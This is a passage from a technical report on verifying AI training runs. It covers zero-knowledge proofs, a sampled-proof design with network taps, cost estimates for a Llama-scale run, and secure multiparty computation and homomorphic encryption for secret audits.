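3. The developer sends a formula for folding both lists at any point t and multiplying the results: g(t) = (5 + t)(8 + 2t) = 40 + 18t + 2t². The inspector checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
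4. The inspector picks a third random point, 7. The formula gives 264, which is 62 after removing multiples of 101. The developer opens the folded values, 12 from A and 22 from B, and their product is also 264.

If the developer had put 51 in place of 50, folding C would have given 106, which is 5 modulo 101. The developer would then need a false formula with g(0) + g(1) = 5. Two different quadratic formulas agree at most at two points, so the last step would catch the lie with probability at least 99 in 101. With a 77-digit prime, the chance of the lie going undetected is negligible.

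Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so larger matrices need more rounds. Multiplying two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns takes 4.4 trillion multiplications, but the inspector needs only 14 short formulas to check the sum. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the developer's extra work grows with the number of entries in the matrices, not the number of multiplications.

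The developer needs a commitment that can open a folded value without revealing the matrix, which an ordinary hash of the file can't do. Even the folded values 12 and 22 reveal a little, so zero-knowledge versions keep them hidden and prove only that they satisfy the equation. The inspector doesn't have to be present, because the developer can generate each random point by hashing everything sent so far. The exchange then becomes a file that anyone can check later.

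### From old weights to new

For one layer with input X, weights W and activation function f, the equations for an update are:

```
forward:    Z = X × W             Y = f(Z)
backward:   G_Z = G_Y ∘ f′(Z)     G_W = Xᵀ × G_Z     G_X = G_Z × Wᵀ
update:     W_new = W − η × G_W
```

Each G is a gradient, which measures how the error would change with the quantity in its subscript. The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, f′ is the slope of f, ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, and η is the learning rate. Y becomes the next layer's input, and G_X goes back to the previous layer.

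The inspector sees a commitment to the old weights, a commitment to the new weights and the root of the dataset. The proof shows that applying these equations to a batch from that dataset turns the old weights into the new ones. The next update's proof starts from the commitment to the new weights, so the proofs form a chain. As with recomputation, the chain has to begin with weights generated from the declared random seed. Most optimizers store running averages of the gradients, and the commitments have to include those too.

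The commitments also let the developer prove updates out of order. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this to combine similar operations from different layers and updates into one proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Kaizen, which instead links the updates by having each proof also show that the previous proof was valid. The inspector then has to check only the last proof.

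### Activation functions and rounding

Matrix products suit these proofs because they consist of additions and multiplications. ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is harder to prove because a finite field has no natural negative numbers, and no short formula identifies the elements that stand for them. Sun and colleagues therefore split each number into bits, one of which gives the sign. The proof must show that every bit b satisfies b × (b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1, and that the bits together reproduce the number. These checks can add dozens of equations for a single ReLU.

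Rounding causes the same problem. Proof systems store fractions as whole numbers on a fixed scale, so with a scale of 100, 1.25 becomes 125 and 0.50 becomes 50. Their product, 6,250, is on a scale of 10,000, so the developer has to divide it by 100 before the next layer. The proof expresses this division as 6,250 = 100 × 62 + 50. The developer must also prove that the remainder is between 0 and 99, because otherwise a quotient of 10 with a remainder of 5,250 would satisfy the equation.

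Lookup tables avoid much of this work. The two sides publish a table of every permitted input with its correct output, and the developer proves that every pair used in the calculation appears there. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 5, and the developer used 2, 5 and 2. The inspector picks a random β, and the developer proves that

1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5) + 1/(β + 2) = 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5)

The left side has a term for every value used, and the right side has one for every table entry, multiplied by how often the developer used it. If the developer had used a 3, the term 1/(β + 3) on the left would have no match on the right, and the two sides would differ for nearly every β.

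Lookup tables can become too large, especially for softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) solves this by splitting the input into digits. In decimal, e^−123 equals e^−100 × e^−20 × e^−3, so three tables with ten entries each can replace one with a thousand. zkLoRA uses five tables with 65,536 entries each.

Lookups are still slow. Xia and colleagues measured Liao and colleagues' system, now called VeriLoRA, and found that lookups took 27 to 39 percent of its proving time and opening commitments took another 24.5 to 46.7 percent. Proofs are also slow because many of them use numbers about 256 bits wide, while AI chips are built for numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The matrix units that make those chips fast for AI therefore go mostly unused.

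### What existing systems can prove

VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning done with LoRA, a method that uses fewer resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices added to them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes another system for proving LoRA fine-tuning. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a property of the finished model instead of its training. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

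| System and task | Weights | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL, one update on 64 images | 10 million | under 1 s | – | – |
| Kaizen, one update on 16 images | 10 million | 22 min | 1.36 MB | 0.1 s |
| VeriLoRA, one fine-tuning step on one text | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s | 136–233 MB (commitments) | 1.9–3.7 s |
| VeriLoRA, measured by Xia and colleagues on 2,048 tokens | 7 billion | 253 s | – | 40 s |
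| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning*, one step on 2,048 tokens | – | 17–31 s | – | under 0.2 s |
| zkLLMPoT, loss on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 s | – | under 0.5 s |

These times come from different hardware and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Kaizen's 22 minutes include linking each proof to the previous one, and its proof stays at 1.36 megabytes regardless of the number of updates. Liang and colleagues cite a lower figure for Kaizen, about 15 minutes. An earlier version of zkDL proved an update of a 200-million-weight network in under a minute, with a proof of less than 20 kilobytes, according to an abstract published by the cryptologists' association IACR (2023). VeriLoRA's proving times exclude the 156 to 554 seconds it needs to make the commitments.

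Proving a modest fine-tuning run is already realistic. At the speed Xia and colleagues measured, proving a run on 10,000 texts of 2,048 tokens each would take about 29 days on one A100, or about a day on 30 A100s. The inspector would need another 110 hours to check the proofs if each text had its own. A linked proof like Kaizen's would remove most of that checking time, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* also combines the proofs of all steps into one certificate.

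Liang and colleagues' method suits a different claim, that a model meets the limit on loss that OpenAI has suggested. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks the text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. If the computation grows in proportion to the model's size and the text's length, testing a 405-billion-weight model on a million tokens would take 92 A100s about a day. That would be affordable, but the estimate is based on separate timings of the main operations, not a complete proof. The method also tests a copy of the model with rounded weights, whose loss may differ slightly from the original's. The auditor has to show the developer the text, and the proof doesn't show how much computing or which data went into the model.

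Zero-knowledge proofs depend on correct code as well as correct mathematics. Xia and colleagues tested a public version of zkLLM, a system for proving that a model's output is correct, and found that its proofs still passed after someone changed the weights, because the program never tied the weight values to the claim. The two sides would therefore have to read the checking code as carefully as they would in a neutral facility.

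### The cost for a run like Llama's

The 253 seconds that VeriLoRA took for 7 billion weights and 2,048 tokens come to about 1.8×10^−11 seconds per weight per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 15.6 trillion tokens, that gives

1.8×10^−11 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13 ≈ 1.1×10^14 seconds

or about 3.5 million years on one A100. If Meta had used 16,384 A100s, the proof would have taken about 215 years, roughly 1,200 times as long as the 67-day run. Finishing in 67 days would take 19 million of them.

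The true multiple would probably be higher, closer to 1,800, because LoRA doesn't calculate gradients for the original weights, and those gradients account for about a third of the arithmetic in full training. Chips newer than the A100 would lower it somewhat. Committing to all the weights again after each update would add little, because each update covers millions of tokens. But nobody has built a prover for a model spread over thousands of chips.

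Baker and colleagues (2025) gave a much higher estimate, that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) cite this estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* and consider it accurate for systems of this kind. At that multiple, the proof would keep Meta's chips busy for about 92,000 years. The same calculation with zkDL's figures gives a multiple of about 100,000, assuming each weight is used once per image. The 2025 estimate therefore seems reasonable for zkDL but too high for VeriLoRA, at least for the easier job of fine-tuning. Even the lower multiple rules out proving every update of a frontier run.

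Better hardware would help, but less than the reported speed-ups suggest. One GPU design that Xia and colleagues reviewed made sumcheck almost eight times as fast but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, because the commitments then became the bottleneck. They also made four improvements to zkLLM, which reduced the total time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Even if researchers made the whole process a hundred times as fast, proving Llama's run would still take more than ten times as much computing as the training.

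### Arithmetic that the chip never did

A chip that keeps three significant digits may add 1,000, 4 and 4 and get 1,000 or 1,010, depending on the order of addition. A proof system working with whole numbers always gets 1,008, so it would give a valid proof of a result that the chip never produced.

The same gap affects every update because AI chips train with floating-point numbers, which they round after each operation, while the systems in the table prove a fixed-point version of the calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think this is acceptable for a model's answers but not for training, where the inspector wants to know what the chips did. Small differences add up over many updates, so a developer who proved a fixed-point rerun could have a valid proof for a different model from the one it sells.

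The developer could accept small differences between the proved result and the real checkpoint after each update, as *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* allows. As in recomputation, a cheat could exploit this tolerance, and the proof's tiny error probability would no longer apply to changes within it.

If the developer trained in fixed-point numbers from the start, the proof would cover the real calculation. Xia and colleagues report that small language models give nearly the same output with 12-bit whole numbers, but it's still unclear whether such formats are accurate enough for training. The developer could instead prove each floating-point operation exactly, including its rounding. That would multiply the number of equations that take a lot of computation to prove, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would do it only for a random sample of values.

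### What the proof leaves open

The usual proofs hide the weights and data but reveal the architecture and training method. Under zkDL, for example, the prover and verifier agree in advance on the structure of the network, the number of updates, the optimizer and the learning rates. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public checking program contains the training process, which is often a trade secret.

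A valid proof also does not show where the data came from. It shows that the weights came from the dataset with root D, but the developer chose what to put in that dataset. It could commit to text copied from a rival's model, label it as web pages and then prove honest training on it. Even a proof that the dataset contains no passages from a forbidden list would not show who wrote the text it does contain.

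*Verifiable Fine-Tuning* ties the training items to a committed list of sources and licences, and its proof fails if the developer uses an item that the policy doesn't allow. The inspector still needs a reason to believe the list, which the data's original owner can sometimes provide. For example, a bank could publish a commitment to the records it has released for training, and the developer could then prove that every item in its dataset is among them. Most web pages have no owner who has published such a commitment, so for most of a language model's training text the inspector would have only the developer's own labels.

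## Using sampled zero-knowledge proofs for a very large run

Proving every update of a run like Llama's would take more than a thousand times as much computing as the training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose recording hashes of the whole run and proving only values that the inspector picks at random. They also want the proof to cover the rounded arithmetic the GPUs performed, so that it applies to the model the developer trained rather than a fixed-point copy. Their design covers the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights on every token. When they published it in June 2026, most of it had not been implemented.

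### Recording the run as it happens

Before training, the developer publishes one hash that commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a training specification. The specification is a machine-readable description of a complete training step, including each layer's operations, the number format, the order in which the chips add numbers and the random seeds. The developer keeps the specification secret, whereas in Liang and colleagues' method the auditor knows the architecture.

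During training, the GPUs hash six arrays of numbers in every layer at every step: the layer's input and output, and four intermediate results of attention. Each array produces one Merkle root, which makes 756 roots per step for a model with Llama's 126 layers. The roots go into a chain of hashes, so the developer can't replace an early root without changing every later hash in the chain.

A developer could still invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened, so the design adds devices on the cables between servers. The inspector can install a passive tap that copies and hashes the traffic, or accept programmable network cards that attest to their firmware. The cards are easier to deploy, but the inspector must again trust their maker and its keys. Neither device monitors traffic between GPUs inside the same server, and the security analysis assumes that nobody tampers with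 the taps.

The inspector commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only after signing the end of the finished chain. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries to check. This prevents the developer from preparing for the checks and the inspector from choosing them based on what it would like to learn.

To answer the inspector's request for a sampled value, the developer needs the weights from that step. It would keep the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes for a model of Llama's size and cover about eight minutes of training at Llama's speed. For older steps, it would have to replay the training exactly from a checkpoint. If the developer can't produce a sampled value, it fails the check, and the inspector doesn't draw a replacement.

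### Proving one sampled number

Suppose the seed picks one entry in the result of a matrix multiplication. The developer reruns that step on its own GPUs and passes the numbers to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system that proves that a public program ran correctly on hidden inputs. The program does the following:

1. It hashes the secret specification and compares the result with the published hash.
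2. It checks the row of inputs and the column of weights against their Merkle roots.
3. It multiplies and adds those numbers in the GPU's order, with the GPU's rounding, and compares the result with the sampled entry.
4. It checks the entry against the Merkle root of the output.
5. If the value went to another server, it checks that the same value appears at the right place in the recorded traffic.

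The inspector sees the roots, the proof and the word "pass".

Step 3 accounts for nearly all the computation. Sumcheck would take much less, but it adds the numbers in a different order from the GPU, so rounding would make it reject correct results. The program instead splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits and checks the rounding with whole-number equations, about 90 for each multiplication and addition. An entry that sums 16,384 products takes about 1.5 million equations. Checking every entry of one such matrix product for a 2,048-token text would take 5×10^13 equations, while checking 4,605 entries takes about 7×10^9.

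### Three kinds of proof and a running FLOP count

A first-step proof ties the secret specification to real hardware. The inspector picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer then trains on them for one step from the committed starting weights and proves the result. The developer can't prepare the answer in advance because it doesn't know which items the inspector will pick.

The prover can generate proofs of sampled steps during the run or after it. Each proof can cover a single operation, one layer, several consecutive layers or a whole step.

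A running limit adds a rule to every step proof. For a compute cap, the rule is:

```
count after step t  =  count after step t−1  +  FLOP in step t
count after step t  ≤  cap
```

The program calculates the FLOP in each step from the specification. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B with 16 million tokens per batch, a step takes 6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.6×10^7), or about 3.9×10^19 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the developer could prove steps up to about step 257,000, and no valid proof could exist for any later step. The same mechanism can limit the number of steps, rule out a reinforcement learning phase or cap the share of data that a public classifier flags.

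Since the developer proves only sampled steps, each count usually starts from a number that no proof has checked. This hardly matters when all steps are the same size, because the inspector can simply multiply. The real difficulty is making sure that the declared steps match the training that took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that large lies about compute are easy to catch:

| What the developer hides | What exposes it | Checks needed |
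|---|---|---|
| A wider model | Weights don't fit the committed tree | 1 |
| Extra layers | Gradients don't match, and the network carries more traffic | 1 |
| Twice the declared data | Inputs are missing from the committed dataset | 7 for 99% |
| 10% more data than declared | Inputs are missing from the committed dataset | 49 for 99% |
| Extra steps | Taps record more exchanges than the chain has steps | A count |

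If a developer trains on α times the declared data, only a fraction 1/α of the inputs comes from the committed dataset, so Q random checks detect the false declaration with probability 1 − α^−Q. For example, if a developer trains on 15.6 trillion tokens, the amount used for Llama, but declares 4 trillion to stay under the EU threshold, α is 3.9 and four checks would detect the false declaration 99.6 percent of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute claim this way costs $15,000 to $25,000.

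The step count needs a rule for crashes, because the taps record an update again if it is repeated after a crash. Without such a rule, comparing the two counts would make an honest developer look dishonest.

### What the samples can miss

The odds of catching a wrong entry follow the same formula as the odds of picking a false segment in recomputation. If 1 percent of the entries in an array are wrong, 4,605 samples all miss them with probability 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. The figure gets worse quickly as the error shrinks:

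| Share of entries wrong | Chance that 4,605 samples find one | Samples needed to miss with probability 10^−20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | All but certain | 4,605 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 46,052 |
| 0.01% | 37% | About 460,000 |
| 0.001% | 4.5% | About 4.6 million |

These probabilities apply to one array in a step that the inspector has already picked, but the inspector also has to pick a false step. If 1 percent of steps are false and the inspector checks 1,000, the probability that it misses every false step is 0.99^1000, or 4.3×10^−5, and this limits the guarantee for the whole run. A single false step would almost always escape detection, as it does with recomputation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore call the scheme "detection-grade".

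An error in 0.01 percent of entries is harmless for a compute cap, because nobody can hide a meaningful amount of training in it, but it could matter a lot for a claim about data. In a batch of 16 million tokens, 0.01 percent is 1,600 tokens, or about two pages of text. A developer could replace two declared pages with two forbidden ones, and only the comparison between the batch and the committed dataset would show a mismatch. Checks on the later layers would pass because the GPUs did process the swapped text.

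If a developer did this at every step, checking ten steps would expose it with 99 percent probability. But if the developer swapped two pages at only 1,000 of the 1.15 million steps, the model would still train on about 2,000 forbidden pages. An inspector who checked 1,000 steps, taking 4,605 samples of each step's input, would have only about a 27 percent chance of noticing.

Tampering with weights is harder to assess. In a model like Llama, 0.01 percent of the weights is 40 million numbers, and it isn't clear whether changing so few could plant a particular behaviour. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open how small a change could benefit a cheat. More samples would help, but the computation needed rises in proportion, so each proof would take a hundred times as much computation with 460,000 samples per array.

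Faulty chips can make an honest developer fail these checks, as they can in a neutral facility. Based on error rates in large data centres, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent miscalculations in a run of this size. If 1,000 of the steps in Llama's run contained a miscalculation and the inspector checked 1,000 steps, an honest developer would have a 58 percent chance of failing at least one check. If the inspector forgave such failures, a cheating developer could blame its own on faulty chips, and telling the two apart is still an open problem.

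### Projected costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the developer's overhead for a run like Llama's at 2 to 10 percent of an assumed $100 million training budget.

| Item | Share of training cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Making training deterministic | 1.6–8.2% | Measurements on a model with 7 billion weights |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Projection for an improved program |
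| Sampled proofs | 0.33% | Projection |
| First-step proof | Under 0.01% | Projection |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Projection |

Even the measured line comes from just eight H100s, where the overhead was 1.6 percent with sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 percent with 8,192. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the higher figure is the relevant one. The paper's appendices report that fixing the order of addition slows the backward pass of attention by 23 to 82 percent. This is compatible with 8.2 percent overall because that pass takes up only about a tenth of a step. Both its share of the step and the slowdown grow with sequence length. The faster fixed-order programs that appeared in 2026 should reduce the overhead.

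Meta's run split each layer among the eight GPUs in a server, which the measurements also leave out. Those GPUs have to add up their partial results in every layer. The best available setting that adds them in a fixed order cuts the speed of that exchange by 64 percent, which could make each step 6 to 10 percent longer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the GPUs to hide most of the delay by calculating during the exchange, and they propose writing a custom program to remove it. The current hashing program also adds more overhead than the projected one, at 1.6 to 3.3 percent. If every source of overhead were at the top of its range, the total would be a little over 20 percent.

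The proofs cost only 0.33 percent of the training budget because they check little of the run. Of its 100,000 steps, only 10 are proved in full. The other proofs cover 10,000 single operations, 500 single layers and 100 groups of six layers. A full-step proof costs about $14,000, so proving the 1,000 steps assumed in the 4.3×10^−5 figure would cost $14 million, or 14 percent of the training budget. If 1 percent of steps were false throughout, the cheaper mix would almost certainly detect at least one. If those steps were false in only one of their 126 layers, the 10,000 single-operation proofs would have about a 55 percent chance of detecting one.

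Even $14,000 may be far too low, because the calculation assumes 2,048 tokens per step, while most of Llama's updates covered millions. The number of tokens has little effect on the cost of checking most sampled entries, but each entry in a weight matrix's gradient is a sum over every token in the batch. With 16 million tokens, checking 4,605 entries of every such gradient would cost about 200 times as much, or roughly $3 million per step. The developer could divide the batch into small pieces and prove a random selection of them, but the inspector could then also miss a lie in a piece that wasn't selected.

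The budget also leaves out the taps. Each tap has to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and clusters like Meta's usually have one link of that speed per GPU. If a $4,000 FPGA of the kind Cankaya and colleagues priced could handle all eight links of a server, equipping 2,048 servers would cost about $8 million. The inspector could reuse the FPGAs for later runs, so this cost isn't prohibitive, but it is as large as the biggest item in the table.

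The authors also assume that each GPU can prove a million equations per second, which they say may be optimistic. Even so, their design is plausibly the first that a developer could afford for a run of this size, because it proves only a sample of the computation.

### What still has to be invented

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months from June 2026. They expect chips made for verification to take six to ten years. Their schedule depends on solving 13 open problems. They single out three that could hold up the rest, including building a fixed-order attention program with less than 5 percent overhead on long sequences and matching recorded traffic to the arrays it carried. The matching is difficult because Nvidia's communication software changes the layout of its messages with its settings and often sends partial sums, so nobody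 can currently tie the bytes a tap records to a particular array reliably.

The third is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, which calculates the gradients. According to the paper's overview, nobody has proved it for a network with a million weights, but earlier results seem to contradict this. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, proved complete updates of a network with 10 million weights. VeriLoRA proved fine-tuning steps on models with up to 13 billion weights.

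The fuller problem statement resolves the contradiction. It requires a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with at least a million weights, and the gradients must match the GPU's floating-point results bit for bit. Kaizen proved whole-number arithmetic for an image classifier. VeriLoRA worked with language models, also in whole numbers, but covered only LoRA fine-tuning. Neither meets these requirements. The design already has the necessary parts, since the backward pass uses the same multiplications, table lookups and hash checks as the forward pass, but nobody has combined them at that size. According to the proposal, this is the riskiest milestone, and a fundamental obstacle would force a redesign of the protocol.

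Much of current training falls outside the design. In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, a small network selects which parts of the model process each token during the run, so the developer would have to commit to those selections and prove them too. In reinforcement learning, the proof would have to cover the text the model wrote and the grades it received. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would begin with maths and code, where a fixed rule can do the grading. Training across several sites raises the question of who controls the cables between them. They describe all of these as additions to the protocol, but a cap enforced without them would miss many of the models it was meant to cover.

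### Work since the proposal

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hoped that a version of sumcheck that tolerates small errors might check matrix products more efficiently, which would remove much of the overhead. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended such a method from single sums to whole calculations with many layers. The prover and verifier agree on a tolerance. An honest result within a tighter limit always passes, and a result outside the tolerance almost always fails.

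This doesn't yet solve the problem, because the method measures distance from the exact answer, not from the GPU's output. In the earlier sum of 1,000, 4 and 4, a tolerance of 10 would accept both of the chip's possible answers. A cheat could therefore make small changes everywhere, as with recomputation that allows a margin. Sampling catches tiny changes if they are widespread but can miss a large one in a few places, so using both methods might work better than either alone. The precision that Das and colleagues can guarantee is sufficient also grows with the number of layers, so a deep network could take a lot of computation.

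A group at the University of Birmingham is working on the same question. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, it and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, where Peigné-Lefebvre works, both discussed using zero-knowledge proofs to show how much computing a training run used. The *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) lists Birmingham's Pascal Berrang as a speaker. Berrang leads a project on verifying AI safety guarantees without revealing the model or its data, funded by the British research agency ARIA. However, the selected publications on Berrang's homepage don't include one on training compute.

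Wang, the third author of the June paper, has since won a grant of about $8,000 a month to continue the theoretical work. According to the application, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (Manifund, 2026), the most likely failure is not finding a protocol that is secure and also requires little enough computation to be practical.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives zero-knowledge proofs a smaller role. Its main plan also uses network taps and random samples from committed records, but checks the samples in an isolated facility. Proofs are its "tentative plan B", to be used if they mature enough to be the better option. Both plans need taps and committed records, so developers could start installing and testing those before anyone knows whether the proofs will work.

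## Checking with secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption

Liang and colleagues' proof of a model's loss doesn't work with a secret test, because the auditor has to show the developer the test's text. A neutral facility could keep both the model and the test secret, if the two sides can agree on a machine. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) needs no shared machine. The developer and the inspector each use their own computers, exchange messages that look random, and learn only the verdict. Homomorphic encryption lets one side do all the computing while the other side's data stays encrypted.

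### Splitting a secret into shares

The arithmetic is again modulo 101. Suppose 7 is one of the developer's weights and 5 is a number from the inspector's test. The developer picks a random number, 60, keeps it and sends the inspector 48, because 60 + 48 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. The numbers 60 and 48 are called shares. The inspector can't learn the weight from 48 alone, since any weight could have produced it. The inspector splits 5 into 20 and 86 in the same way and sends the developer 20.

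To add the secrets, each side adds its own shares, without sending any messages. The developer gets 60 + 20 = 80, and the inspector gets 48 + 86 = 134, which is 33 modulo 101. These add up to 113, which is 12 modulo 101.

Multiplication needs a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. Each side holds a share of each number without knowing the number itself.

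| | Developer's share | Inspector's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, the weight | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| y, the test number | 20 | 86 | 5 |
| a | 90 | 14 | 3 |
| b | 41 | 64 | 4 |
| c = a × b | 70 | 43 | 12 |

1. Each side subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. The developer sends 71 and 80, and the inspector sends 34 and 22.
2. Both can now work out d = x − a = 4 and e = y − b = 1. Since a and b are random, d and e reveal nothing about 7 and 5.
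3. The product is xy = c + db + ea + de. Each side calculates this from its own shares, but only the developer adds de. The developer gets 25 and the inspector gets 10, which add up to 35.

Each triple can be used only once, because reusing it would reveal the difference between two secrets. A third party, the dealer, can hand out triples before the calculation starts. The dealer never sees the weights or the test, but if it told the inspector that a is 3, the inspector could add d and recover the weight. The two sides can also generate triples without a dealer, but this takes much more computation and communication.

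Functions such as ReLU are harder because a share doesn't show whether the secret number is negative. The two sides have to convert their shares into shares of the number's bits and work through a comparison circuit, exchanging messages at each stage.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

A toy scheme, far too weak for real use, shows how homomorphic encryption works. The inspector's secret key is 1,009. To encrypt a digit, the inspector adds a random multiple of 10, called noise, and a random multiple of 1,009. To decrypt, the inspector divides by 1,009 and reads the last digit of the remainder.

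```
encrypt 3:   3 + 20 + 5 × 1,009  =  5,068
encrypt 2:   2 + 40 + 8 × 1,009  =  8,114
multiply:    5,068 × 8,114       =  41,121,752
decrypt:     remainder 966, last digit 6
```

The developer can do the multiplication without knowing the key. But the remainders have grown from 23 and 42 to 966, nearly as large as the key. If the developer multiplies by the encrypted 3 again, the remainder should be 966 × 23 = 22,218. That is larger than the key, 1,009, so the inspector gets a remainder of 20 and reads 0 instead of 8.

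Real schemes have the same problem. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs 32,768 numbers into one encrypted block. After at most 12 multiplications in a row, the block needs bootstrapping before it can be multiplied again. To bootstrap it, the developer carries out the decryption steps under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key, and gets a fresh encryption of the same numbers. This is slow because decryption is a long calculation and every step operates on encrypted data. One bootstrap takes 18.8 milliseconds on an H100, according to *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026). At the speed Meta reached in training, the same chip could do 7.5 trillion ordinary operations in that time.

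### Who has to be honest

An MPC protocol's guarantee depends on how many parties collude and whether they follow its rules. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes protocols that need an honest majority from those that stay secure even if all parties but one are corrupt. A three-party protocol that needs an honest majority tolerates one corrupt party, but two who collude can break it. An inspector and a developer who don't trust each other need a protocol that stays secure when only one of them is honest. If they use a dealer, it must not collude with either of them.

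Most fast protocols also assume that all parties are honest-but-curious, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a system for running language models on two servers, assumes that at most one server is corrupt and that even this one follows the protocol. This assumption fits poorly with Shavit's covert adversary, who cheats when it can avoid being caught.

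A developer can easily cheat in such a protocol. If it adds 1 to its share of the product above, the result is 36 instead of 35, and the inspector sees nothing wrong. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri et al., 2025) shows that errors of this kind are enough to corrupt a model or extract training data with essentially no risk of detection. An attacker can also flip the result of any comparison by changing a single bit. Since a pass-or-fail check ends with a comparison, a developer who expected to fail could change the result to a pass.

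Protocols with malicious security prevent this by attaching a tag to every shared value. The tag is the value multiplied by a secret number that neither side knows. If that number is 9, the tag for 35 is 315, or 12 modulo 101. To pass off 36 as the result, the developer would also have to change the tag to 21, which it can't do reliably without knowing the secret number. With a large enough modulus, the chance of guessing correctly is negligible.

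The tags add overhead. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares dealer-based protocols for running BERT-Base, a small language model, on a single text. The dealer has to send 17.1 gigabytes of one-time material if both sides are honest-but-curious and 37.6 gigabytes if one may cheat. Even with the tags, a party that sees the verdict first can stop the protocol before the other receives it. An agreement would therefore have to treat a broken-off check as a refusal to be inspected.

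Homomorphic encryption gives the inspector less assurance. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built THEMIS, a system in which a server runs a language model on a client's encrypted text and returns an encrypted answer. They assume that the server follows the protocol, and they don't try to protect the weights from the client. The scheme would keep an inspector's test secret, but it doesn't verify the computation by itself, so a dishonest developer in the server's place could run a weaker model and return an answer that still decrypts correctly.

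### What researchers have trained so far

This line of work goes back to SecureML (2017). Later frameworks such as Piranha (2022) also trained networks from scratch, mostly image classifiers. Keller and Sun (2022) calculated exponentials and divisions directly, which gives more accurate results than approximating whole functions with a few simple pieces.

Work on language models came later and has so far mostly been limited to fine-tuning. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the whole training step, including the backward pass, inside MPC and revealed only the finished result. They trained a small adapter for RoBERTa-large, a model with about 355 million weights, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 16 examples of each. The earlier *SecP-Tuning* (2025) avoided the backward pass by trying many candidate prompts and keeping what worked. The table compares these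 results with the MPC training that Lycklama and colleagues measured and with Zhang and colleagues' work on encrypted data. A dash marks a figure that is left out or not applicable.

| Task | Weights in the model | Time | Traffic per party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, one pass through the data (MPC, 2024) | 3.9 million | 15 hours | – |
| BERT, one pass through 2,500 examples (MPC, 2024, extrapolated) | 85 million | 5.4 days | – |
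| RoBERTa-large, all weights (MPC, 2025) | 355 million | 65.9 hours | 67.4 TB |
| RoBERTa-large, prompt only (MPC, 2025) | 355 million | 8.8 hours | 14.2 TB |
| RoBERTa-large, adapter only (MPC, 2026) | 355 million | 2.5 hours | 3.9 TB |
| Two-layer BERT-style model, one batch of 16 texts (homomorphic encryption, 2026) | – | 11 minutes | – |

The 2.5-hour run used a fast local network. Over a simulated long-distance link, the same job took 27.7 hours. Xie and colleagues also made the task easier than an inspection would be by treating RoBERTa's original weights as public and both parties as honest-but-curious. Multiplying a shared number by a public weight needs no messages, while multiplying it by a secret weight uses up a triple.

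The last row is for a single batch, not a complete training run. The 919 bootstraps took 407 of its 650 seconds, even though Zhang and colleagues had already made the whole process eight times as fast as earlier work. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a larger model, with a billion weights. To do this, they had the data's owner take part throughout and sent only the heaviest calculations to other machines, in encrypted form.

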